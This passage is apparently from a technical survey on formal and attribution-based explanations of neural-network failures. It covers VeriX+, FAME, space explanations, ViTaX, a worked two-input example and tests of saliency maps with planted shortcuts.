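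De Palma and colleagues regard the pixels with counterexamples as the most informative part of the explanation. This is reasonable as a rough ranking, but a counterexample here doesn't prove that the pixel is needed. The unresolved pixels were free at the same time, and changing them alone might have changed the label. In the paper's example, a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, the usual algorithm proves that it can free the eighth feature, but FaVeX finds a counterexample for that feature because it has also left the unresolved seventh one free.

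The table gives average results for the three methods. The networks, distances and computers differ, so it shows what has been feasible and doesn't rank the methods. The last two rows are averages over only three images.

| Method | Task and network | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels held | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Digits, 20 ReLUs | 0.05 | 180 | 28 s |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.01 | 356 | 251 s |
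| Merged units | Digits, 1,400 hidden units | 0.01 | 204 (after 100 s) | 122 s |
| Merged units | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 231 (after 10,000 s) | 10,235 s |
| FaVeX | Digits, 20 ReLUs | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| FaVeX | Digits, about 25,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 255 (94 unresolved) | 613 s |
| FaVeX | Digits, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 (249 unresolved) | 4,447 s |
| FaVeX | Photographs, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.06 | 733 (266 unresolved) | 6,533 s |

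Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid choosing an order in advance. One can't simply test every feature alone and free all those that pass, because two features may be harmless separately and decisive together. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the two sensors are an example. FAME instead uses linear relaxation to work out how much each feature could contribute to a change of label. Let $b_i$ be an upper bound on label $i$'s lead over the present label at the input itself, which is negative if the bound is any good. Let $c_{ij}$ be the most that freeing feature $j$ could add to that lead. Then it is safe to free a whole set $F$ at once if

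$$b_i + \sum_{j \in F} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every other label } i.$$

In the two-sensor network, the readings add up to 0.3 more than the flag requires. Freeing one sensor can use up 0.2 of this margin, so there is room to free only one. Choosing the largest set of sensors that fits within the margin is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

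If the bounds are loose, FAME will hold more features than it needs. It therefore shrinks the range of permitted changes and repeats the calculation, then tests the leftover features individually. It can then attack the network to find which held features are necessary, and run VeriX+ on the rest. The number of features this removes measures how many extra features FAME held because the bounds were loose. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium-sized and large networks. They also computed explanations for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods are intractable. Those explanations are sufficient for the network but minimal only relative to the bounds.

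### Size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation can help detect failures. On one of the digit classifiers Wu and colleagues tested, VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. Small changes can easily overturn a label that depends on many pixels staying fixed, and wrong answers tend to be fragile in this way.

Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot a network's mistakes from its confidence and the size of the explanation. The classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on samples where half the predictions were wrong. Mistakes are much rarer in normal use, where the digit network is wrong about 6% of the time. If the classifier were 82% accurate on both right and wrong predictions, fewer than one in four of the predictions it flagged would be wrong.

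Explanation size worked better for unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave another digit classifier grey versions of photographs and traffic signs. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a traffic sign did 98% of the time. Size did better than the network's confidence in both cases. But photographs look nothing like digits, so the test provides little evidence about subtler cases, such as letters or badly scanned digits. Confidence also requires no extra computation, whereas VeriX+ took an average of 42 seconds per digit on this network.

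An operator can use size this way without reading the explanation. They learn that the output is fragile, but not what caused it.

### Large, arbitrary and hard to read

An abductive explanation that lists 399 pixels, about half the image, is of little use. This is especially a problem when investigating failures, because the explanations are largest when the network is wrong.

The explanations are this large partly because the verifier can't resolve some pixels, as with the 452 unresolved ones, and better verifiers would make them smaller. Their size also depends on the network. When Wu and colleagues trained the digit classifier to resist adversarial examples, the average explanation fell from 399 pixels to 311 for wrong answers and from 177 to 128 for correct ones. A large explanation may therefore be an accurate account of a fragile output.

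The arbitrariness is a more serious problem. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example where $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_1\}$ are both minimal, and finding the smallest set generally takes too much computation because the number of candidates can be exponential. The difference in size can be large in practice. On a traffic-sign network with only 20 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 737 pixels with the original VeriX ordering and 352 with their own, using the same images and $\varepsilon$. A pixel's absence from one explanation is therefore poor evidence that the network didn't use it, since another ordering might have included it.

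Choosing the explanation that looks most sensible confuses plausibility with faithfulness. For a 30 mph sign, VeriX's explanation contained 276 pixels, many of them scattered over the background, while VeriX+'s contained 117, mostly around the "30". Wu and colleagues say that the second makes more sense. It has the advantage of being shorter, but both sets of pixels are sufficient, so the scattered one is just as faithful to the network.

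Anchors, a popular method, looks for sufficient features by sampling, without proving that they are sufficient. In the experiments of Bassan and colleagues, it took about a second or less per image, but its sets were provably sufficient for only 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of photographs. This test is stricter than the one Anchors is designed to pass, which requires only that the prediction hold with high probability. Still, a reader who takes "these pixels are enough" literally would usually be relying on an unproved claim.

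The complaint is much weaker when the features are few and meaningful. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application, and a verifier proves over the whole domain that three entries on the form guarantee refusal. The applicant then knows that changing only the other entries won't help. Neither an attribution nor a single counterfactual could establish that. Even here, the lender should say that other sets of entries may also guarantee refusal.

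### From a proof to a region

An abductive explanation covers very few inputs because it holds some features at exact values. In the three-input example, the inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ form a line segment inside a cube. The segment has no volume, so its coverage of the preimage is zero.

Kolárik and colleagues describe a more general form, the space explanation, which is any formula about the input that guarantees the label. The inputs that satisfy it are an under-approximation of the preimage. For the example, they give one with intervals, $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_3 \ge 3$, which covers about 21% of the inputs with label 1, and one with a slanted boundary, $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$, which covers about 55%.

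They obtain such formulas with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that extracts a reason from a proof. Consider two statements:

- $P$: the input is (1, 1, 3).
- $Q$: the input is in the domain, and the network gives it a label other than 1.

A solver proves that $P$ and $Q$ contradict each other. An interpolant is a third statement $I$ that follows from $P$, contradicts $Q$ and contains only variables that appear in both. The hidden units appear only in $Q$, so $I$ is a condition on the input features alone. Every input that satisfies $I$ gets label 1, because $I$ contradicts $Q$. The original input satisfies $I$, because $I$ follows from $P$.

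The simplified rule for this network shows where the condition comes from. $Q$ implies that $4x_2 - 6x_1 - 5x_3$ is greater than 0, while $P$ implies that it equals −17. One possible interpolant keeps what the proof used from $P$:

$$4x_2 - 6x_1 - 5x_3 \le -17.$$

Another negates what it used from $Q$:

$$4x_2 - 6x_1 - 5x_3 \le 0.$$

The first is a region with the original input on its edge, and the second is the whole preimage. For a real network, the solver has to consider each ReLU's two cases, so the proof has many branches and the interpolant combines many inequalities with "and" and "or". Interpolation algorithms differ in how strong a condition they give, and stronger conditions cover smaller regions. A user can also expand an existing explanation, or let only certain features expand.

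Space explanations connect explanations of single inputs with the computation of preimages. PREMAP covers as much of a domain as it can, but the input an investigator cares about may fall in the part it misses. A space explanation always contains that input. Its main disadvantage is that ordinary interpolation algorithms take no account of readability, and Kolárik and colleagues recommend simplifying or visualising the results. The method is also likely to be slow, because it relies on the same kind of general-purpose solver as MACE.

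### Ruling out one particular mistake

The guarantees so far cover every alternative label at once. ViTaX, the method of Wang and colleagues, covers only one that the user chooses. For a stop sign that the network must not read as "60 kph", it works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by the gradient of the "60 kph" score, ignoring its sign, so that the pixels with the strongest local effect come first.
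2. Take some number of pixels from the top of the ranking and call them $A$. Let each of them change by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, and keep the rest of the image fixed.
3. Ask a verifier whether the lowest possible "Stop" score is still above the highest possible "60 kph" score.
4. Use binary search to find the largest $A$ for which the answer is yes.

The result shows that the network will not prefer "60 kph" to "Stop" even if all these pixels change by up to $\varepsilon$. In an abductive explanation the roles are reversed, so the pixels in the set stay fixed and the others vary. Binary search also makes the set much faster to find, with about ten calls to the verifier for 784 pixels.

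Step 3 is a proof if the verifier is sound, but it covers only one image, one set of pixels, one $\varepsilon$ and one alternative label. The same changes could still turn "Stop" into "No passing", and changes to pixels outside $A$ could produce "60 kph".

The proof doesn't show that $A$ contains the pixels most likely to cause the mistake. Whether it does depends on the ranking, and a gradient can miss pixels that matter only when they change by larger amounts or in combination. Wang and colleagues say that a different ranking can give a different set, and they list combinations of features as future work.

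The table compares ViTaX with the original VeriX and with versions of LIME and Anchors adapted to this kind of question. It gives averages over 100 correctly classified images for each task. "Fidelity" measures how much the worst permitted change to the chosen pixels raises the score of the alternative label, with a penalty if some other label's score rises more. "Stability" is the share of trials in which the network did not predict the alternative label when the chosen pixels stayed fixed and the rest came from images of that label.

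| Task | Method | Fidelity | Stability | Pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LIME | 0.09 | 0.93 | 44 | 3.4 s |
| Digits | Anchors | 0.11 | 0.94 | 42 | 4.1 s |
| Digits | VeriX | 0.16 | 0.99 | 472 | 700 s |
| Digits | ViTaX | 0.56 | 0.97 | 121 | 11.9 s |
| Traffic signs | LIME | 0.32 | 0.60 | 47 | 4.7 s |
| Traffic signs | Anchors | 0.57 | 0.56 | 75 | 8.7 s |
| Traffic signs | VeriX | 0.10 | 0.93 | 765 | 1,536 s |
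| Traffic signs | ViTaX | 0.78 | 0.70 | 31 | 47 s |

ViTaX has the highest fidelity on both tasks, but the measure suits its method. Fidelity is higher for pixels that push the network towards the alternative label, and ViTaX selects pixels by their gradient towards that label. VeriX selects pixels that preserve the current label against every alternative, and it scores best on the measure closest to that aim.

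The pixel counts are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues call the sets minimal and count smaller ones as better, but the algorithm returns the largest set it can prove safe. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee because more pixels can change without causing the mistake. On a small digit network, an exact verifier certified 130 pixels on average and a faster, approximate one certified 111. The approximate verifier's sets were smaller because it could prove less, yet they count as better by the paper's criterion.

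ViTaX also ran on networks with up to 694,000 parameters, in about a minute per image. For these, Wang and colleagues used the verifier CP-Star, which they attribute to a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. Their theorem assumes a sound and complete verifier, so the results for the larger networks are probably best read as holding with high probability.

The main experiments all explain correct outputs. To investigate a failure, one could swap the labels. If the network has misclassified a stop sign as "60 kph", ViTaX could look for a set of pixels where no change of up to $\varepsilon$ would correct the output to "Stop". A large set would mean that slight noise in those pixels did not cause the error, and that an engineer should look for the cause elsewhere.

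## What do the three approaches say about the same failure?

Most experiments so far compare methods of one kind, such as two preimage algorithms, and even the ViTaX comparisons include only methods that explain single inputs. Comparing all three approaches on a realistic network is hard because nobody knows its exact preimage. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out every explanation by hand.

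### A network with two ways to fail

The network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - x_1 - x_2)$$

for inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification flags any output of 0.25 or more. The output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The first unit switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, and the second when it falls below 0.5. An input is therefore flagged when its sum is at least 1.75 or at most 0.25. The preimage consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the square, each with an area of 0.03125, so the total is 0.0625.

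The failure to explain is the input (0.9, 0.95). Its sum is 1.85 and its output is 0.35.

### Scores that change sign

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows a straight line along which the sum rises from 0 to 1.85. The gradient for each input is −1 on the first 27.0% of the line, 0 in the middle and +1 on the last 18.9%, so it averages −0.081. Multiplying this average by each input's change from the baseline, 0.9 and 0.95, gives scores of about −0.073 and −0.077.

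With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is 0 at first and +1 on the last 41.2% of the line. The distances are now 0.4 and 0.45, so the scores are about +0.165 and +0.185.

Both attributions are correct. The first pair adds up to −0.15, because the output is 0.5 at (0, 0) and 0.35 at the input under investigation. The second adds up to 0.35, because the output at (0.5, 0.5) is zero. SHAP has the same problem. It gives each input −0.075 with the first baseline and +0.175 with the second. The corner (0, 0) is a poor baseline here because the network flags it too, and more strongly than the input under investigation.

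Raising $x_1$ to 1 increases the output from 0.35 to 0.45, though someone who saw only the negative scores might expect raising an input to lower the output. That expectation is a simple case of the mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about in their theorem. The gradient, which needs no baseline, is 1 for both inputs and correctly predicts the effect of small changes.

The baseline matters in large networks too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score that combines insertion and deletion. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. These figures measure the quality of the rankings, not how often signs flip.

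Software usually approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, which adds another error. With ten points, starting from the baseline (0, 0), the scores are −0.18 and −0.19, more than double the true values. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid this error by finding every place where the line passes from one linear piece of a ReLU network to another. The gradient is constant between those places, so they can compute the integral exactly by adding up the segments, as in the calculation above. On three networks that classify small photographs, they found that the usual approximation had an average relative error of 25% to 45%.

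The same computation gives an exact slice of the preimage. The network's output is flagged on the first 13.5% and the last 5.4% of the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.95). An engineer would see the second corner in this slice, which the two scores don't show. Sotoudeh and Thakur used such slices to study a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They found a stretch where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back, which their evenly spaced samples had missed. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) extends the idea to two-dimensional slices, with exact maps of the intruder positions that lead to each piece of advice. However, a slice won't show failures outside the chosen line or plane.

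### The nearest counterfactual

The smallest change that clears the flag is to lower both inputs by just over 0.05, to about (0.85, 0.90). The distance is $0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.071. Every closer input has a sum above 1.75, so this is the nearest counterfactual.

The counterfactual is also the most practical explanation for someone who has to correct this one input, but it contains no information about the other corner. An operator could easily conclude that lower inputs are always safer, which the counterfactual doesn't support. Reducing both inputs to 0.1 would give an output of 0.3 and another flag.

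Asking for several varied counterfactuals wouldn't reliably fix this. Every counterfactual is a harmless input, so all of them lie in the band between the two triangles. Some might lie near the lower corner, but none would show that the output there is flagged.

### Regions that are sound but useless

A region can include both corners, but the first attempt at computing one gives a disappointing answer. Over the whole square, the input to each ReLU ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. The upper line for a unit with input $z$ is therefore $(z + 1.5)/4$, and adding the two upper lines gives

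$$f(x) \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{4} + \frac{2 - x_1 - x_2}{4} = 0.5.$$

The sum of the inputs cancels out, leaving 0.5. Since 0.5 is above the threshold everywhere, the over-approximation is the entire square, which is sound but rules out no inputs.

The lower bound does better, proving that the whole upper triangle is flagged when the slopes are 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Swapping the slopes gives the lower triangle instead. No single polytope can include parts of both, because it would also include harmless inputs between them. Coverage therefore can't exceed 50% without a cut.

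The two triangles have equal areas, so an algorithm that maximises volume might return either one. The triangle that doesn't contain (0.9, 0.95) correctly describes a failure, but not the one that prompted the investigation.

Better bounds can't fully solve the problem either. As Kotha and colleagues explain, the tightest convex over-approximation is the convex hull, the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain the preimage. Here it is a hexagon running diagonally across the square between the two corners. Its area is 0.4375, and six-sevenths of it is harmless. Solving their mixed-integer program in enough directions would produce this hexagon, but their linear program still returns the whole square. Repeated tightening doesn't help, because the flagged inputs have sums ranging from 0 to 2, as the whole square does, so neither unit's range narrows.

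Cutting the square where the first unit switches on greatly improves the bounds. Above the cut, the second unit is always off and the network is linear, so the upper triangle is exact. Below the cut, the first unit is always off. The lower bound then gives the exact lower triangle, but the upper bound only shows that the sum is at most 0.75. A second cut, where the second unit switches on, removes this error. Alternatively, INVPROP's repeated tightening can now lower the limit from 0.75 to 0.375 and then to the exact 0.25.

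### From regions to distances

Regions also provide limits on how far away a counterfactual can be. Let $P$ be the preimage, $U$ an under-approximation and $V$ an over-approximation, so that $U \subseteq P \subseteq V$. If $d(x, S)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of a set $S$, then

$$d(x,\, C \setminus U) \;\le\; d(x,\, C \setminus P) \;\le\; d(x,\, C \setminus V).$$

The middle term is the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Any counterfactual lies outside $P$, and therefore outside $U$, so it can't be closer than the edge of $U$. Any input outside $V$ is certain to be harmless and is therefore a counterfactual, so the nearest counterfactual can't be farther away than the nearest input outside $V$.

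The table applies this to (0.9, 0.95) using ordinary straight-line distance. The first row assumes that the algorithm returned the upper triangle.

| Computation | Area proved flagged | Area not ruled out | Distance to nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0.03125 | 1 | at least 0.071 |
| Convex hull | none | 0.4375 | at most 0.158 |
| One unit cut | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.071 |
| Both units cut | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.071 |

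One cut is enough to determine the distance to the nearest counterfactual, even though 80% of the over-approximation is still harmless, because all of the looseness is in the lower corner, far from the input. An investigator who only wants to know this distance can therefore examine only the region around the input.

The bounds can also be uninformative, since the lower bound is zero if $x$ lies outside $U$ and there is no upper bound if $V$ fills the domain. When $U$ consists of many polytopes, finding the distance to the outside of all of them can be slow. Measuring only to the edge of the polytope that contains $x$ is easier and still gives a valid lower bound, but that bound may be small just because $x$ lies near a cut.

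Researchers already use this kind of bracket in robustness verification. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) takes the largest cube around an input in which the label provably can't change, and uses its size as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. That cube is an under-approximation centred on the input. Finding any input with a different label gives an upper bound, so researchers usually don't need to compute an over-approximation.

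The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured it on ten images of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distances at which an attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower bounds. For networks trained to be easy to certify, they were less than 1.5 times the bounds. Tighter linear relaxations of each ReLU did not close the gap. One likely reason is that those methods use no cuts.

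### Where the explanations agree

The three approaches largely agree near the failure. The network is linear for any sum above 1.5, and its gradient there is (1, 1). The slanted edge of the upper triangle is perpendicular to this gradient, and the nearest counterfactual lies in the direction opposite the gradient. Its distance from the failure is 0.1, the amount by which the output exceeds the threshold, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the gradient.

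Integrated Gradients also gives a matching result if the baseline is the nearest point on the boundary, (0.85, 0.90). Each input then gets a score of 0.05, and the scores add up to the excess of 0.1. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar baseline, which should lie on the decision boundary, among realistic data and as close as possible to the input.

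The search for candidates starts at the input and steps towards a random training example of the other class. The steps get shorter as the network's prediction approaches 50%, and the search turns back towards the original class if it crosses the boundary. It stops when the prediction is close enough to 50%. Repeating this gives many boundary points, and the one closest to the input becomes the baseline. On two datasets with two features each, the points matched the boundary found by an exact method, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the closest point. All the experiments used synthetic data, including simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels.

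Morasso and colleagues also want the sign of a score to indicate whether raising a feature moves the input towards a class. With a distant baseline, their attributions had mixed signs, and with a nearby one they were all positive. But this doesn't make the signs more informative. If $b$ is the nearest boundary point and the network is linear between $b$ and $x$, then $x - b$ is a multiple $c$ of the gradient, and the score is

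$$(x_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = c\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

For a flagged input, $c$ is positive, so no score can be negative. The input (0.1, 0.05) in the lower corner also has an output of 0.35. Its nearest boundary point is (0.15, 0.10), and both of its scores are again 0.05. The two failures have identical attributions, but one needs lower inputs and the other needs higher ones. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the two factors in the formula separately for this reason. The first factor, $x_j - b_j$, is the change from the counterfactual to the input, so the counterfactual already provides the direction missing from the scores.

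### Replacing part of an image in every possible way

Images offer a more practical way to combine regions with feature scores. The usual starting point is occlusion, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the simplest method based on altering the input. One slides a patch across the image, replaces the pixels under it with a reference value, and records how much the output falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

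The score can depend heavily on the replacement. In the two-input network, replacing $x_1 = 0.9$ with 0 lowers the output to zero, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0.35. Replacing it with 1 raises the output and gives a score of −0.10. One alternative is to average over many replacements that are likely given the rest of the image, but this requires a model of which replacements are likely.

Another option is to measure what fraction of all possible replacements preserve the output. With $x_2$ fixed at 0.95, the flag remains when $x_1$ is at least 0.8, which is 20% of its range. With $x_1$ fixed at 0.9, the flag remains for 15% of the range of $x_2$. These figures don't depend on a chosen reference value, but they treat all values as equally likely.

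Björklund and colleagues apply this idea to a traffic sign with a "5" on it. They place a 4×4-pixel patch at each position on a grid, let its pixels take any colour, and run PREMAP2 for up to ten minutes per position. They then draw three maps of the image:

- the estimated share of patches that leave the classification correct;
- the coverage that PREMAP2 reached;
- the number of cuts it made before it stopped.

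The first map slightly highlights a patch near the "5". The other two highlight more of the area around the digit, where the preimage was harder to approximate. Björklund and colleagues suggest that the network is especially nonlinear there because some other speed limit signs differ only in the first digit.

The first map is the easiest to interpret. It shows the preimage's volume, estimated by running the network on random patches, so it doesn't need a preimage algorithm. The polytopes add proof that particular patches leave the classification correct. The other two maps measure how much computation the algorithm needed, and loose bounds could make a position look important even if no patch there changed the classification.

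This example is an illustration using one correctly classified image, not a quantitative test of explanations. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) used verified bounds to cover a whole set of altered images instead of sampling replacements, so the basic idea is older than PREMAP2.

A later version of the paper includes a small quantitative test. Björklund and colleagues built images with a traffic sign in one quarter and an unrelated photograph in each of the other three, and trained a network to classify the sign. On 20 such images, they checked whether the pixels each method ranked highest were in the sign's quarter.

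The pixels highlighted by preimage volume were always in the right quarter, but for about a fifth of the images no sampled patch changed the answer, so there was nothing to rank. Patches that change the answer may still exist for those images, since random sampling can miss rare ones. When the researchers also used PREMAP2's running time to rank positions, the results were close to those of SHAP, the best of the three attribution methods they tested. The other two, LIME and LRP, highlighted more pixels outside the right quarter. All three attribution methods took a couple of seconds at most.

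The test is easy to pass because it only checks whether an explanation finds the right quarter of the image. It doesn't involve misclassified images or counterfactuals. The later version also lets users give some patches more weight than others. For a dark photograph, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches brighter than anything else in the picture. The resulting map put even less emphasis on the area outside the sign.

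### No three-way test

No published study seems to have scored regions, attributions and counterfactuals on the same known failures. Existing benchmarks cover one approach, or at most two:

- *CEL* (2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets.
- *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attributions on models built to behave in a known way.
- *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests them on networks with a planted backdoor, where a known pattern in the image triggers a chosen output.
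- *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) compares attributions with scores derived from counterfactuals. It argues that counterfactuals focus on whether a feature is necessary for an output, while other methods tend to focus on whether it is sufficient.

*Less is More* (2025) comes closer to what an investigator needs because it uses real mistakes. It scores attribution methods by masking the parts of an image that each method identifies as causing a misclassification, then checking whether the network gives the right label. This turns an attribution into a kind of counterfactual, but no one computed preimages for comparison.

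Researchers could compare the three approaches on a planted backdoor, because they would know what caused the failure. The network would have to be small enough for preimage algorithms, and the researchers would need a score that is fair to all three approaches. They could measure how well people or programs use each explanation to predict which new inputs will be flagged. In the two-input network, the exact region would allow perfect predictions, while the nearest counterfactual would not help with predictions about the lower corner. But that score favours regions, because they are meant to show which inputs are flagged. Measuring how quickly someone can correct a single input would favour counterfactuals for the same reason.

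## Do these explanations help people find and fix the cause?

An explanation can identify exactly which inputs a network fails on without giving the reason. When Forets and Schilling inverted their parabola network, the computed intervals showed exactly where it extrapolated badly, but not that its training samples were all much closer to zero. To find the cause, an engineer has to know where the training samples were and connect that to the failures.

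### Where a network fails and why

Explanations of single inputs can miss the cause in the same way. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a shortcut, a red patch, in the training images for a network that tells sheep from cows. The network then mistook a sheep for a cow in a test photograph. Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights areas of an image, couldn't reveal the cause because the photograph didn't contain the patch. The researchers then found the training image that had most influenced the prediction. It showed a sheep, and a map of its most influential pixels highlighted the patch.

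A counterfactual search could in principle find this shortcut by adding a red patch to the photograph. But a faint change to many pixels would probably also flip the label and count as closer to the original, so the search would be more likely to return that change.

Many people who deal with a failure don't need to know its cause. An operator keeping an aircraft out of unsafe states only needs to know which states are unsafe. A monitor can reject bad inputs without a theory of why they are bad, and an engineer may be able to remove failures just by retraining the network on them. The argument for computing regions of failing inputs is strongest when the specification covers every input the system will meet. When it doesn't, knowing the cause helps people predict failures on the inputs it leaves out. An engineer who knows that a classifier relies on one hospital's watermark can expect failures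 at other hospitals, while a region computed around one X-ray covers only variants of that X-ray.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can't help anyone find a fault in a network if it would look the same for a different network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem in attribution methods that produce maps of an image. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels, so it memorises the training images but only guesses on new ones. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

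The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, but the signs of the scores stopped matching the original almost immediately. The outline persists because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which makes the picture itself visible in the map.

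*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. The researchers built images that contained two objects and trained networks to label them by only one. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed the weight test. The earlier result was probably different because an ordinary photograph has one main object, which the maps for a trained network and a random one can both highlight. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the images as well as the method.

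Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the task someone has in mind.

Other explanation methods share this problem with attributions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparently significant brain activity. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomized. Some of the activity inside the untrained model correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted the sentiment better than chance.

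Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the first result, but the second is harder to dismiss because even random weights preserve some information about the words. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only effects that exceed those found in the copy. Few checks take less effort, and researchers could apply this one to most of the single-input methods in earlier sections.

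### Planted faults

A stronger test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four:

- backgrounds that gave away the label;
- wrong labels on a tenth of the training images;
- weights reset to random values by accident;
- test images of a kind the network had never seen.

For the first fault, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. They then compared the maps from all 15 attribution methods with two reference maps of the background, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The similarities ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for a reference built from attributions for empty backgrounds, but from 0.06 to 0.70 for one that marked the whole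 background equally.

The methods were much less useful for finding wrong labels. For a mislabelled training image, the map was nearly the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. This may not be entirely a flaw in the methods, because a faithful map should look much the same in both cases if the network still gave the image its true label after training on the wrong one.

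In the accompanying study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For a sound network, the median ratings with the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3. For a network trained on wrong labels they were 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly said they rejected it because its predictions were wrong. For the network that relied on backgrounds they were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended it. Most had noticed that the map highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but they weren't sure how to interpret it.

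Adebayo and colleagues note that anyone can spot a mislabelled dog, so people might rely more on the maps in less familiar tasks. They also cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which such maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in the background experiment. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, they trained a network on the same data and showed that it could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be right, but the experiment would count it as wrong.

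Their own design removes this ambiguity. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network can do better than chance only by using the alteration, so a correct attribution should assign nearly all of its total score to the altered area.

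They trained 100 networks, of which 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. No method came consistently close to the right answer on these 70. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that made up 40% of the image, where randomly scattered scores would have put 40%. The maps were also better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the network had responded to its absence. A network could classify an X-ray as healthy only because it lacks the cancer clinic's watermark, and the map would give a misleading reason.

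They ran a similar test on text. In 12,000 beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network classified new reviews with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, so someone reading the weights would have had almost no clue that the network relied on articles. Networks that first select a few words and then classify from those alone selected the articles almost perfectly. But when a second set of articles carried no information, these networks often selected some of those too.

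Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it in a real investigation. The engineer should train a network that is certain to use a known feature, apply the method, and check that it finds the feature. This takes one extra training run and tests the method on the kind of data the engineer works with.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

In all of these tests, the researchers knew where the answer was, but an engineer with a new network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to associate one class with a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more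 than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if every signal switched fewer than 10%.

When the image contained a tag, the maps for the faulty network highlighted it reasonably well, but the maps for the sound network often did too. On the dog photographs, the gradient map for the network that ignored the tag was closer to the ideal "only the tag matters" map (0.76) than the gradient map for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

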